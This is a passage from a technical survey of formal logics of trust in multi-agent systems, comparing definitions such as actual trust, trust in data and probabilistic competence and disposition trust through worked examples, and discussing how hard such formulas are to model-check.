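
- Tp(i, j, ψ, φ) means that i trusts j to bring about φ, given that the precondition ψ holds. It requires ψ to be true in the present state and φ to be true in all other trust-accessible states.
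- Tc(i, j, ψ, φ) means that i trusts j about φ when ψ holds. ψ need not be true now, but it must be true in at least one trust-accessible state.

If ψ is "the battery is charged", then Tp is false in s2 and s3, whatever the clerk believes. Tc can still be true in both states, as dispositional trust can. If the designer leaves out the precondition, trust depends entirely on the accessibility relation. A designer might link every state to states in which the parcel arrives because the vehicle has a good record, and the clerk would then trust the vehicle even while looking at an empty display.

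TCTL includes the operators of CTL, so it can express how trust changes over time, such as that the clerk trusts the vehicle until it fails. Drawel and colleagues check such formulas by translating them into CTL. The check shows what follows from a given pattern of trust, but not whether the pattern is right. Akintunde and colleagues object that it is unrealistic to assume trust relations are known in advance.

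### Trust as verified ability

Akintunde and colleagues derive trust from the model instead. Their notion of "actual trust" uses an operator from alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a generalisation of CTL that describes what groups of agents can achieve. ⟪Γ⟫X φ means that the agents in the group Γ have a joint strategy that makes φ true at the next step, whatever everyone else does. Each agent also has a fixed, publicly declared set of goals that it intends to achieve. T_i(Γ, φ), "i trusts Γ to bring about φ", is true if both of these conditions are met:

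- K_i ⟪Γ⟫X φ: in every state that i cannot tell from the actual one, Γ is able to bring about φ.
- φ is among the goals that all members of Γ intend.

In s2 and s3 the clerk does not trust the vehicle in this sense, whatever her opinion of it or its record, because it cannot deliver and she can never rule out the actual state. She does not trust it in s1 either. The display reads "full" in both s1 and s2, so she does not know in s1 that the battery is charged. She would trust the vehicle only if she could see the battery or if the display were never wrong.

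Actual trust is therefore closer to knowledge than to everyday trust, since nobody can have it in a trustee that lacks the ability. Akintunde and colleagues base the case for their definition partly on studies in which people overtrusted robots that they had seen malfunction. Under their logic, those people would not count as trusting the robots at all.

The definition's knowledge requirement conflicts with their own example, in which a sender transmits a bit to a receiver over an unreliable channel and waits for an acknowledgement. Akintunde and colleagues conclude that the sender trusts the receiver from the start, because they count only the state in which the bit has arrived as accessible. But the sender cannot tell that state from the one in which nothing has arrived, and a receiver without the bit cannot complete the exchange at the next step. Applied strictly, the definition therefore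 implies that the sender does not trust the receiver until the acknowledgement arrives.

Because of the condition on intentions, trust in a group does not necessarily extend to a larger group that contains it, even though in ATL the larger group can do anything the smaller one can. Suppose the clerk trusts a vehicle and a loading robot together to deliver the parcel. If an agent that intends the parcel *not* to arrive joins them, the three have no shared intention to deliver it, so she does not trust the enlarged group.

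Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that finding out an agent's true intentions is an open problem. They assume that every agent has declared its true intentions, so their definition does not cover agents that declare one goal and pursue another. The definition also covers only what a group can achieve in a single step. A delivery with several stages needs a multi-step version, which they leave for future work.

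### Trust in data

The clerk's mistake in s2 comes from the display, and she might make the same mistake about any vehicle. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (Jiang, Naumov and Zhang, 2025) makes data the object of trust. A data variable, such as a display reading or the text of a news report, has a value in each state. The model specifies the states in which the variable is trustworthy, meaning that its value there reflects the facts. People may trust an untrustworthy variable or distrust a trustworthy one.

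The formula B^T_X φ means that, if the variables in the set T are trusted, the values of the variables in the set X inform the belief that φ. The formula is true in a given state if φ is true in every state where all the variables in T are trustworthy and the variables in X have the same values as in the given state.

Let r be the reading on the display. In s2, the states with the same reading are s1 and s2, and r is trustworthy only in s1. The vehicle can deliver in s1, so B^r_r (the vehicle can deliver) is true in s2. The belief is false because r is trusted but not trustworthy. If T is empty, no states are excluded for lack of trustworthy data, and the operator becomes K_X, knowledge based on the data in X. K_r (the vehicle can deliver) is false in s2, and it is also false in s1 for the same reason that the clerk lacks actual trust there.

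What trust adds to belief is summed up in the Trust axiom:

B^T_X (B^T_Y φ → φ)

Someone who trusts T believes that any belief based on trust in T is true. The clerk cannot both trust the display and believe that it gives a false impression. The axiom is valid because the outer operator ranges only over states in which T is trustworthy. When the inner operator is evaluated at such a state, it ranges over that state too, so if B^T_Y φ is true there, φ is also true there. The inner formula, B^T_Y φ → φ, can be false on its own, as it is in s2.

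Trusted data can also conflict. If two readings cannot both be right, there may be no state in which both are trustworthy, and B^T_X φ is then true for every φ, including contradictions. The person must stop trusting some of the data, but the logic does not determine which data to reject.

The 2025 logic also has a publication operator, [X], where [X] φ means that φ is true after the values of X become public. Jiang and colleagues apply it to a false report of explosions at the White House that hackers posted on the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. The S&P 500 share index fell by 0.95% within two minutes. The hackers, and anyone else who knew the text beforehand, could know that its publication would lead people who trusted the account to believe the economy was about to decline. People who trusted the account but had not seen the text could not foresee this, because as far as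 they knew, the next tweet might be about a wedding.

*The Logic of Doxastic Strategies* (Jiang and Naumov, 2024) adds strategies that an agent believes will work because it trusts certain data. Its example closely resembles the delivery vehicle one. In February 1991, President Bush praised the Patriot missile for intercepting 41 of 42 Scuds. Ten days later, a Patriot system failed to stop a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. The system had been running for over 100 hours, and rounding errors had thrown its clock off by about 0.34 seconds, long enough for a Scud to travel more than 500 metres.

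Unlike the vehicle with the flat battery, the Patriot was able to succeed. Some launch direction would have hit the Scud, but the system could not work out which because it had the wrong time. The definition of actual trust does not rule out such cases, because it requires the trustor to know that a successful strategy exists but does not require the trustee to know which one. A commander who knew that the Scud was within the Patriot's reach could therefore have met the definition even on the day the system failed. Herzig and colleagues note the same gap in their own condition on power, using the example of a thief who can open a safe only by knowing the combination. They suggest adding a requirement that the trustee believe its action will work.

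### Where the verdicts differ

For each logic, the table shows whether the clerk trusts the vehicle to deliver. The last row, where she trusts the display, instead shows whether she believes that the vehicle can deliver.

| Form of trust | s1: charged, reads full | s2: flat, reads full | s3: flat, reads empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrent trust | yes | yes | no |
| Liau's operator | as the model specifies | as the model specifies | no, if the vehicle has told her it will deliver |
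| Tp, with a charged battery as precondition | depends on the given relation | no | no |
| Actual trust | no | no | no |
| Belief from the trusted display | yes | yes | no |

The disagreement about s2 comes from treating trust as a fact about different things. Singleton (2021) observes in *A Logic of Expertise* that trust in a source is a property of the trustor, while expertise is a property of the source. Occurrent trust and belief from data fit that division because they depend on the clerk's state of mind. Actual trust depends on both a fact about the vehicle and what the clerk is in a position to know about it.

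Which kind of trust to use depends on the question. Occurrent trust helps predict whether the clerk will hand over the parcel, whereas actual trust indicates whether she has adequate grounds for doing so. To express that her trust is misplaced, a formula must combine both kinds of ingredient, such as her occurrent trust and the vehicle's inability to deliver. A logic that has only actual trust cannot express this, which matters when judging whether people's trust in a machine is warranted.

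### Is trust transitive?

Suppose the clerk trusts a dispatcher to get the parcel delivered, and the dispatcher trusts the vehicle. Under Herzig and colleagues' definition, the clerk does not necessarily trust the vehicle. Her trust consists of beliefs about the dispatcher, and she may never have heard of the vehicle or may have just seen its empty display.

The inference needs further premises. Let χ be the statement that the vehicle is able to make the trip, will deliver the parcel by making it, and intends to make it. With i for the clerk and j for the dispatcher, the premises are:

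- Bel_i Bel_j χ: the clerk believes that the dispatcher believes χ.
- Bel_i (Bel_j χ → χ): the clerk believes that the dispatcher is not mistaken about this.

Together they imply Bel_i χ, and since the clerk also wants the parcel delivered, she trusts the vehicle. She must be confident in the dispatcher's judgement of vehicles, since trusting the dispatcher to load parcels carefully would not be enough.

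In Liau's logic a similar principle, transferability, is an optional axiom:

B_i T_jk φ → T_ik φ

Under this axiom, if i believes that j trusts k on φ, then i trusts k on φ. As it stands, the axiom is implausible because it does not require i to trust j. If the clerk believed that the most gullible person at the depot trusted someone on φ, she would trust them on φ too.

For actual trust, however, the corresponding principle can be proved if knowledge replaces belief. Suppose the clerk knows that the dispatcher actually trusts the vehicle. Then the vehicle can deliver in every state she cannot rule out, because the dispatcher could not actually trust it in a state where it was unable to. The clerk therefore knows that the vehicle can deliver, and since its intentions are public, she trusts it too. The principle holds only because the definition of actual trust excludes mistaken trust.

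A belief can pass from one person to another when both trust the same data. If the clerk trusts T and believes that the dispatcher's trust in T leads to the belief φ, the Trust axiom implies that she also believes φ. If they trust different data, the axiom does not imply that she shares the dispatcher's belief. For example, the hackers knew what readers of the Associated Press would believe but did not believe it themselves.

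In TCTL, whether trust is transitive depends on the relations the designer supplies. In later work discussed by Akintunde and colleagues, Drawel and colleagues trace how trust spreads through a network to whole groups, but the network must also be specified in advance.

### Must the trustee intend to help?

Castelfranchi and Falcone's fourth condition is that the trustor believes the trustee intends to do α. The trustor need not believe that the trustee intends to help. Herzig and colleagues list several reasons why a trustee might intend to act. It may expect a reward, obey a rule or wish the trustor well, and it may not be aware of the trustor's goal. They define two of these cases formally. A trustee is willing to act *for* the trustor if it intends to do α whenever it believes the trustor wants it to do α. It is obedient if it intends to do α whenever it believes it is obliged to do α.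 Trust can rest on either, so a courier who cares only about following the rules can be trusted to deliver a parcel.

Some game theorists go further and hold that trust exists only where the trustee has a selfish reason to let the trustor down. Castelfranchi and Falcone reject this as too narrow, because two people who carry out a joint plan rely on each other and so need trust, even if both want the plan to succeed.

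Actual trust has the most demanding condition on intentions, because the trustee must intend the outcome φ itself. Suppose a courier intends to drive the parcel to the customer's address, but only to collect a fee. If delivery is not among the courier's declared goals, the clerk does not trust the courier to deliver, even if she knows the parcel will arrive. In the bit transmission example, Akintunde and colleagues assign an intention even to the environment, which represents the faulty channel.

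A trustee need not have intentions. Castelfranchi and Falcone require only the trustor to have a mind, and their earlier *Principles of trust for MAS* (1998) starts from reliance on objects and tools. With a tool, the trustor believes that it will do what the trustor needs, instead of holding a belief about its willingness. Trust in data works the same way, since a display has no intentions.

Aldini and colleagues leave the grounds for trust entirely open. In their logic, ψ is trusted on the basis of φ if the trustor believes φ and believes that φ supports ψ:

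T_φ ψ = B φ ∧ B (φ ⇝ ψ)

The arrow means that ψ is true in the most likely situations in which φ is true. Here φ could be the vehicle's intention to deliver, its licence or its good record. The arrow allows for exceptions, so the clerk can believe that a good record supports delivery without believing that a good record and a flat battery together do. In s3 she believes that the parcel will not arrive, but she still believes that the vehicle has a good record and that a good record ordinarily supports delivery. By the definition, she therefore still trusts, on the basis of the record, that the parcel will arrive.

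Another drawback of this flexibility is that trust based only on a record does not distinguish a vehicle that cannot deliver from one that will not. Charging the battery helps only in the first case.

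## How can a degree of trust be calculated?

Probabilistic Rational Temporal Logic (PRTL*) has separate operators for trusting that an agent can do something and trusting that it will. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) calls these competence trust and disposition trust. Each has a value between 0 and 1. *Cognitive reasoning and trust in human-robot interactions* (2017), an overview of the logic, gives the example of one agent having "99% trust" in another's ability or willingness to perform a task.

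The distinction comes from Castelfranchi and Falcone, who also hold that people rely on someone only if their degree of trust exceeds their personal risk threshold. PRTL* has a counterpart to this threshold. Its definitions are easiest to follow in Huang and colleagues' running example, a small investment game.

### The trust game

Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice withholds her money, both keep what they have. If she invests it with Bob, he turns the combined 15 dollars into 40 and then either shares the money equally or keeps all of it. Each cell of the table gives Alice's final amount and then Bob's.

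| | Bob shares | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests | 20, 20 | 0, 40 |
| Alice withholds | 10, 5 | 10, 5 |

A selfish Bob would keep the money, so a selfish Alice who foresees this withholds hers. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. But Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in an earlier paper with the same title, point out that most people invest in experiments. The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers has suggested including trust in the payoffs. Bob then gains an extra 5 for winning Alice's trust if he shares, and loses 20 for forfeiting it if he keeps the money. Sharing is now worth 25 to him and keeping only 20, so he shares and Alice does better to invest. The old pair of choices is still an equilibrium, but only because Bob's choice makes no difference while Alice withholds. Kuipers (2018), in *How can we trust a robot?*,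 argues more broadly that agents who maximise only their own utility tend to exploit each other's vulnerabilities and so eliminate trust.

Huang and colleagues get the same cooperative result without including trust in the payoffs. They model what Alice and Bob want and what each believes about the other, and let these beliefs influence each agent's actions. The underlying model is a stochastic game, in which each agent chooses an action at every step and the combination of actions determines the probability of each possible next state. When players take turns, the one who is waiting performs a "silent" action.

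### Hidden goals and intentions

A state of the game contains the physical facts and each agent's goals and current intention. Goals are lasting attitudes. Alice is either active or passive, and Bob is either an investor, who seeks long-term profit, or an opportunist. An agent may have several goals, even inconsistent ones, but only one intention at a time.

Each intention has a rule for choosing actions. Alice's intention follows her goal. She invests with probability 0.9 if she is active and 0.3 if she is passive. Bob intends either to share or to keep, and he always does what he intends.

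The model has temporal transitions, in which agents act, and cognitive transitions, in which an agent's goals or intention change. In the trust game, Alice and Bob first acquire their goals, and then Alice acts. If she invests, Bob forms an intention and carries it out. Each player sees the other's actions but not the other's goals or intentions, though they can tell when the other forms an intention. Both have perfect recall of what they have observed.

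The model contains two sets of intentions for each agent:

- **Legal intentions** are those the agent is allowed to adopt in a given state.
- **Possible intentions** are those it might actually adopt, given the history so far. An intention strategy assigns a probability to each legal intention after each history, and the possible ones are those with a probability above zero.

Every possible intention is legal, but a legal intention may not be possible. After Alice has invested, sharing and keeping are both legal for Bob. If he is an opportunist, only keeping is possible.

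### One agent's estimate of another's mind

Since Alice cannot see Bob's goals, she needs an estimate of them. PRTL* represents this with preference functions, which, despite the name, have nothing to do with what Alice would like. They give the probabilities that she assigns to Bob's changes of goals and intention. The game uses these values:

- Bob thinks that Alice is active with probability 2/3 and passive with probability 1/3.
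- Alice thinks that Bob is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist.
- Alice thinks that, after she invests, an investor will form the intention to share with probability 3/4 and an opportunist never will.

Huang and colleagues suggest basing such numbers on past experience, personal preferences or social norms, and giving all options equal probability when there is no information. They also mention sensors that estimate a person's trust from brain activity and skin response. But trust is difficult to measure. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, a later paper by Yu, Dong, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, models the interaction as one in which the robot cannot observe the human's trust directly.

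An agent calculates the probability of a history by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. It uses the model's probabilities for physical actions and its own preference functions for another agent's changes of mind. It treats its own changes of mind as certain because it knows what they are.

Two agents can therefore assign different probabilities to the same event. Suppose that Alice is active, Bob is an investor, and neither has acted yet. For Alice, the probability that both end up with 20 dollars is 1/2 × 9/10 × 3/4 = 27/80, or about 34%. Bob knows that he will share if she invests, so for him the probability is 1/3 × 3/10 + 2/3 × 9/10 = 7/10.

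As in an interpreted system, an agent cannot distinguish two histories in which it has made the same observations. PRTL* adds weights to these alternatives. Agent A's belief that the actual history is h is a conditional probability:

b_A(h) = Pr_A(h) / (sum of Pr_A(h′) over all histories h′ that look the same to A as h)

This is Bayes' rule. When Alice invests, Bob uses it to update his belief about her goal:

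| Alice is | Bob's prior | Probability that she invests | Product | Bob's belief after she invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passive | 1/3 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 1/7 |
| active | 2/3 | 9/10 | 6/10 | 6/7 |

If she had withheld her money, the products would have been 7/30 and 2/30, and his belief that she is active would have fallen to 2/9. (Some published figures differ because of slips. One example gives Bob's prior that Alice is passive as 1/2, and another swaps his two priors and does not update them after Alice's move.)

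Bayes' rule cannot correct a false belief that an agent holds with complete certainty. Suppose Alice is certain that Bob is an opportunist, but he is really an investor and shares the money. She had assigned probability 0 to what she observed, so the formula divides 0 by 0 and leaves her with no belief. Modellers can prevent this by giving every legal goal and intention at least a small probability.

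### Intentions that follow from beliefs

An intention strategy has to cover every history, and if Alice and Bob play repeatedly there are infinitely many. Huang and colleagues therefore generate it from a finite list of guards. A guard is a formula about an agent's own beliefs or trust that determines when the agent adopts an intention, given its goals. Bob has four:

| Bob's goal | Guard for sharing | Guard for keeping |
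|---|---|---|
| Investor | he believes with probability above 0.7 that Alice is active | he does not believe this |
| Opportunist | never true | always true |

An investor, Bob, starts with a belief of 2/3 that Alice is active, which is below his threshold for sharing. Her investment triples the odds that she is active and raises his belief to 6/7, or about 0.86, so he shares. It would also lead any other investor whose prior was above 7/16 to share.

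Guards can also return a number instead of true or false. Suppose the guard for sharing returns Bob's degree of belief that Alice is active, and the guard for keeping returns his degree of belief that she is passive. Bob's strategy then assigns each action a probability equal to its guard's value divided by the sum of the two values. If Bob is an investor, he shares with probability 6/7 and keeps with probability 1/7.

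Beliefs about guards can also update preference functions. If Alice knows an investor's true-or-false guards, she multiplies her estimate for each intention by 1 if its guard is satisfied and by 0 if not, and rescales. This raises her estimate that the investor will share from 3/4 to 1. If she knows nothing about his guards, her estimate stays at 3/4, as in the worked example.

### The operators

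PRTL* keeps the temporal operators, the quantifiers over runs and the probability operator P, and adds six new operators. In the table, φ is evaluated at the end of a history and ψ on what may follow it.

| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| G_A φ | φ is true whichever of its possible goals A adopts |
| I_A φ | φ is true whichever of its possible intentions A adopts |
| C_A φ | φ is true for at least one legal intention that A could adopt |
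| B_A≥q [ψ] | A's belief in ψ is at least q |
| CT_A,B≥q [ψ] | A's competence trust in B to bring about ψ is at least q |
| DT_A,B≥q [ψ] | A's disposition trust in B to bring about ψ is at least q |

The subscript distinguishes G_A from the temporal operator G, "always".

Although I_A is called the intention operator, I_A φ does not mean that A intends φ. For example, Bob does not intend Alice's investment, but once she has invested, I_Bob (Alice has invested) is true because no intention he might adopt can change the past. To express that Bob intends to share, a modeller can add an atomic proposition that is true in exactly those states where he currently intends to share. Huang and colleagues do this for goals, with a proposition that is true when Alice is active.

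PRTL* also lets agents change their intentions at any time, and does not define commitment as Cohen and Levesque or Rao and Georgeff do. But the evaluation of a probability, belief or trust formula assumes that no agent's goals or intentions change from then on. This assumption causes no problem in the trust game because Bob acts immediately after forming his intention. For a delivery with several stages, the calculation would ignore the possibility that the vehicle changes its intention halfway.

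### Belief, competence trust and disposition trust

All three values are weighted averages over the histories that the trustor cannot distinguish from the actual one. Let Pr(h, ψ) be the probability that ψ comes true after history h, and let h + x be the history h followed by the trustee's adoption of intention x. The values are:

- Belief: Σ b_A(h) · Pr(h, ψ)
- Competence trust: Σ b_A(h) · max Pr(h + x, ψ), over all *legal* intentions x of B
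- Disposition trust: Σ b_A(h) · min Pr(h + x, ψ), over all *possible* intentions x of B

Competence trust is based on the best that B could do, while disposition trust is based on the worst that B might do. These formulas assume that an agent's goals and intention determine how it acts. The general version drops this assumption and includes A's strategy in the definition. The probability is then the highest that A can guarantee, whatever the other agents do.

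Suppose Alice is active and has just invested, and ψ is "Bob shares at the next step". She has learned nothing about Bob from her own move, so she still gives each of his two possible goals a probability of 1/2.

| Bob is | Alice's belief | Best legal intention | Worst possible intention | Alice's estimate that he will intend to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| investor | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| opportunist | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
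| **Weighted average** | | **competence trust: 1** | **disposition trust: 1/2** | **belief: 3/8** |

Bob can share regardless of his goals, so Alice's competence trust is 1. Her disposition trust is 1/2 because an investor is certain to share and an opportunist is certain not to.

The last value, 3/8, is Alice's belief once Bob has formed an intention that she can't see. Huang and colleagues assign it to an earlier point in the game, before he has formed an intention, but the probability that he will share is not yet fixed then. Afterwards, she gives probability 3/8 to an investor who intends to share, 1/8 to an investor who intends to keep, and 1/2 to an opportunist who intends to keep.

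Alice's disposition trust and her belief differ because they draw on different information about Bob. Disposition trust uses his actual intention strategy, in which an investor always shares after Alice invests. Belief uses her preference function, which gives sharing a probability of 3/4. If Alice knew Bob's guards, she would raise this estimate to 1, and both values would be 1/2. Huang and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to her inaccurate prior knowledge of Bob.

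Disposition trust can never be higher than competence trust, since the worst possible intention cannot be better than the best legal one. It therefore depends on ability as well as willingness. Suppose a clerk sees "full" on the delivery vehicle's charge display and puts the probability that the battery is charged at 0.9. The vehicle always intends to deliver and succeeds whenever the battery is charged, but no intention can move it if the battery is flat. Her competence trust and disposition trust are therefore both 0.9, and her doubt concerns only the vehicle's ability. Alice's competence trust in Bob is 1 and her disposition trust is 1/2, so she doubts only his willingness. Comparing the two values therefore distinguishes a trustee that is unable to do the task from one that is unwilling.

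The same degree of trust can rest on different beliefs. A second clerk might be certain that the battery is charged but know that the vehicle completes only 90% of its trips, so her trust is also 0.9. After one failed trip, the first clerk will conclude that the battery was flat, while the second has no reason to change her estimate. The nested formula B_clerk≥0.9 [P≥1 [F delivered]] can distinguish them. It means that the clerk is at least 90% sure that delivery is certain, which is true only of the first clerk.

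The trust operators also omit the trustor's goal, so unlike Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition, they do not separate trust from prediction. In one of Huang and colleagues' example formulas, Alice trusts Bob, with a value of at least 0.9, to keep the money, which can hold even if she does not want him to keep it. A modeller can exclude such cases by requiring that Alice has ψ as a goal.

For an upper bound ("at most q"), competence trust takes the lowest probability over legal intentions, and disposition trust takes the highest over possible ones. After Alice invests, CT_Alice,Bob≥1 [Bob shares] and CT_Alice,Bob≤0 [Bob shares] are therefore both true. The first means that Bob can make sharing certain, and the second that he can rule it out.

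If the trustor can observe everything, including the trustee's goals and intentions, only one history remains, so there is nothing to average and belief reduces to probability. B_A≥q [ψ] is then equivalent to P≥q [ψ]. CT_A,B≥q [ψ] is equivalent to C_B P≥q [ψ], which means B has a legal intention that gives ψ a probability of at least q. DT_A,B≥q [ψ] is equivalent to I_B P≥q [ψ], which means ψ has at least this probability whatever B might come to intend.

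### The trustee's real intentions

Huang and colleagues point out a problem with their own definition of disposition trust. It makes Alice's trust depend on Bob's real intention strategy, but she generally cannot see his intentions. They limit the problem by using only the set of intentions he might adopt after each history, not their probabilities.

A drawback of this limit is that an unlikely intention counts as much as a likely one. Suppose Bob uses the numerical guards, so that an investor shares with probability 6/7. Keeping the money is now possible for an investor too, so the worst case is 0 whatever Bob's goal is. Alice's disposition trust falls from 1/2 to 0, although an investor would still usually share. Huang and colleagues advise giving agents few possible intentions at a time, ideally one. In this example, both legal intentions are possible for an investor, yet his contribution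 to Alice's competence trust is based on a probability of 1 and his contribution to her disposition trust on a probability of 0. This conflicts with Huang and colleagues' remark that the two kinds of trust differ only if some legal intention is not possible.

The alternative that they discuss replaces Bob's strategy with Alice's preference function. She would then use all her estimated probabilities, since they represent information she really has:

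Σ b_A(h) · Σ (A's estimate that B will adopt x) · Pr(h + x, ψ)

In the trust game this gives 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 3/8, the same as the belief that Alice will have once Bob has formed his intention. The numerical guards would not affect this result unless she learned of them. With this definition, however, disposition trust would no longer be equivalent to I_B P≥q [ψ] when the trustor can observe everything. Formulas about what one agent believes about another's trust would also require preferences over preferences. Huang and colleagues kept the simpler version to avoid that complexity at an early stage.

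The alternative better predicts whether Alice will rely on Bob, because she can act only on what she believes about him. The published definition mixes her uncertainty about his goals with facts about how he behaves given those goals, so, like the actual trust of Akintunde and colleagues, it depends partly on the trustee. It can help a designer who knows the trustee's program and wants to know how much trust the trustee deserves from someone with Alice's information, but it does not describe Alice's state of mind.

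The choice also matters when one agent reasons about another's trust. Huang and colleagues suggest that Bob might decide whether to share by considering how much Alice trusts him, as in this formula:

B_Bob≥0.7 [DT_Alice,Bob≥0.5 [F Bob shares]]

The formula means that Bob is at least 70% sure that Alice's disposition trust in him is at least 0.5. With the original guards, it is true after she invests, because her disposition trust is 1/2 whether she is active or passive, so Bob is certain of it. But the formula could not serve as the guard for his choice at that moment. Under the published definition, her trust depends on which intention he might adopt, which the guard is supposed to determine. Using Alice's prior estimates instead would remove this circularity.

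### Dependence

Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguish needing someone from merely being better off relying on them. Huang and colleagues call these strong and weak dependence, and define both by comparing what A expects with what a change of intention could bring about.

For example, suppose Bob will keep the money unless he changes his mind. After Alice invests, her belief that he will share is 0 as long as his intention stays the same, but her competence trust is still 1.

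A depends strongly on B for ψ at level q if exactly one of B_A≥q [ψ] and CT_A,B≥q [ψ] is true. Alice depends strongly on Bob at level 0.9 because she does not currently expect him to share, but he could make sharing certain.

A depends weakly on B if A expects a better result from B changing its intention than the best A could achieve by changing its own. By Alice's estimates, Bob will share with probability 3/8 if he reconsiders. No intention she could now adopt would make him share, so the best probability she can achieve by changing her own is 0, and she depends weakly on him too.

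Huang and Kwiatkowska's earlier definition of strong dependence instead requires A to have disposition trust in B at level q without already believing ψ at that level. Under that definition, Alice would depend strongly on Bob at level 0.5 but not at 0.9. The later definition is closer to the ordinary idea of need, since people can need someone who will probably refuse to help.

Strong dependence is also meant to cover the opposite case, in which ψ will come about *unless* B adopts some intention, but the formula does not capture it. Suppose Bob's default is to share, but he could still keep the money. Alice believes that he will share, and her competence trust is 1 because the definition takes his best option. Both formulas are true, so she does not count as dependent, although he could ruin her. More generally, competence trust cannot be lower than belief as long as B is allowed to keep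 its current intention. Combining B_A≥q [ψ] with CT_A,B<q [ψ], which takes the trustee's worst legal option, could express this case.

Huang and colleagues offer a non-probabilistic alternative that avoids the problem. It requires B to have one legal intention that makes φ impossible for A, and another that leaves A able to achieve φ. Bob depends on Alice in this sense for his profit, because he can make one if she invests her money but not if she withholds it.

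### How trust changes with experience

In Huang and Kwiatkowska's example, Alice invests only if her disposition trust in Bob is at least 0.7. If she applied this rule to the value of 1/2, she would not invest. She would then never see what Bob does with an investment, so her trust could never rise.

Huang and colleagues propose repeated play as an application but do not work it out. We can carry the same numbers forward if goals stay fixed and Bob uses his true-or-false guards. Suppose Alice instead invests once and Bob shares. She can then be certain that he is an investor, because she thinks an opportunist never shares. When she invests again, Bob's belief that she is active rises from 6/7 to 18/19, which is still above his threshold. Her disposition trust in him is now 1.

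If Bob keeps the money, Alice considers two explanations. She had given a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 to his being an investor who keeps it, and 1/2 to his being an opportunist. Her belief that he is an investor falls to (1/8) / (5/8) = 1/5, and so does her disposition trust if she invests again. In fact an investor would have shared, so Bob must be an opportunist and will keep her money again. Alice still thinks he may be an investor because she underestimates how reliably investors share.

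Perfect recall also becomes less realistic as the game goes on, since people tend to remember recent experiences better than old ones. Huang and colleagues propose adding memory decay to the logic. Discarding sufficiently old memories would also let an algorithm check every PRTL* formula, which no algorithm can do in the current logic.

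## Which of these formulas can a computer check?

Algorithms can check formulas about time, knowledge and probability separately, but none can check every PRTL* formula. A model-checking problem is decidable if one algorithm gives the right answer for every finite model and every formula of the logic. If no such algorithm exists, the problem is undecidable, though particular cases may still be easy. For example, Alice's trust in Bob is easy to work out by hand because their game ends after a few moves.

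Decidable problems differ in how fast the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The running time of a polynomial-time algorithm grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory limited in the same way. The hardest problems in it are called PSPACE-complete, and the known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case.

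### Time and knowledge

CTL takes polynomial time. The algorithm starts with the innermost part of the formula and finds all the states where it is true, then moves outwards. MCMAS, the model checker for interpreted systems, extends this method to knowledge. As Raimondi explains, it treats K like AX ("in every next state"), but follows the accessibility relation instead of the transitions. For the gripper with a working status light, it would check AG (fault → AF K fault) as follows:

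1. The formula "fault" is true in s1 and s2.
2. For K fault, discard every state that is linked to a state outside this set. The person cannot tell s1 from s0, so only s2 remains.
3. For AF K fault, start with s2 and add any state whose successors are all in the set already. Repeat until nothing changes. This adds s1, but not s0, where the system can stay for ever.
4. There is no fault in s0, and AF K fault is true in s1 and s2, so the implication is true everywhere.

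Step 3 is a fixed-point computation, which repeats an operation until the result stops changing. Checking K takes only a single pass, but checking common knowledge also requires a fixed point. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose a technician can see the gripper but not the light. In s2 both people know of the fault, but the technician cannot tell s2 from s1, where the light is still green, and so does not know that the other person knows. MCMAS would start with s1 and s2, discard s1 because of the person's link to s0, and then discard s2 because of the technician's link to s1, leaving no state in which the fault is common knowledge.

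Checking formulas about belief, goals and intentions takes just as little computation if the model supplies a relation between states for each. Rao and Georgeff's logic is harder to handle because its worlds are trees, related to one another by pruning branches. According to Huang and colleagues, the only attempt at model checking such logics ignored the internal structure of the worlds.

Model checking LTL is PSPACE-complete. The usual method, which Bollig describes, translates the negated formula into an automaton that accepts the runs violating the requirement, then looks for such a run in the system. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. Model checking is also PSPACE-complete for CTL*, which combines LTL and CTL (van der Meyden and Patra, 2015, *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*).

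Requirements are usually short, so in practice the number of global states matters more than their length. Raimondi's sample agent has one variable with three possible values and one with two, which gives it six local states. Ten such agents can have 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, global states, and twenty can have more than 10¹⁵. MCMAS stores whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compressed graphs of true-or-false choices, so it doesn't have to list the states one by one. In 1990 Burch, Clarke and colleagues used such diagrams to check hardware models with more than 10²⁰ states. The compression works better on more regular sets, so the number of states alone does not predict the running time.

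### Memory of past observations

Under perfect recall, an agent can know a fact in a state after one history and not know it in the same state after another. The algorithm can no longer simply mark the states where K φ is true, and there are infinitely many histories. Bollig's solution is to replace each history by the set of states that the system could be in. After each observation, the algorithm follows every transition from the current set that fits the observation, and collects the results. K φ is true if φ is true throughout the set. (If φ concerns the future, each state first gets an extra component that tracks whether φ is true.)

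A finite model has finitely many sets of states, so the problem remains decidable, but the computation can be enormous. A system with 10 states has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of states. For "the technician knows that the operator knows", the algorithm must also track which set of states the operator might consider possible. There are 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 pairs of a state and such a set, and the number of sets of these pairs has over 3,000 digits. In Bollig's construction, every further level of nesting adds another exponential. The problem is non-elementary, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time for all formulas.

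However, few requirements need perfect recall. If the light flashes red once and the operator remembers it, the modeller can add a "has seen red" variable to the operator's local state. This at most doubles the number of states, and MCMAS can then check the formula as usual.

### Strategies under imperfect information

Checking a formula of ATL, the logic of what groups can achieve, also takes polynomial time if every agent can see the whole state, because the algorithm can then check each state separately for a suitable group action.

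With imperfect information, an agent must choose the same action in all the states it cannot distinguish, so a choice that works in one state may fail in another. If agents remember only what is in their local states, there are finitely many strategies, and an algorithm can search through them. This problem is NP-hard, and the search can take exponential time.

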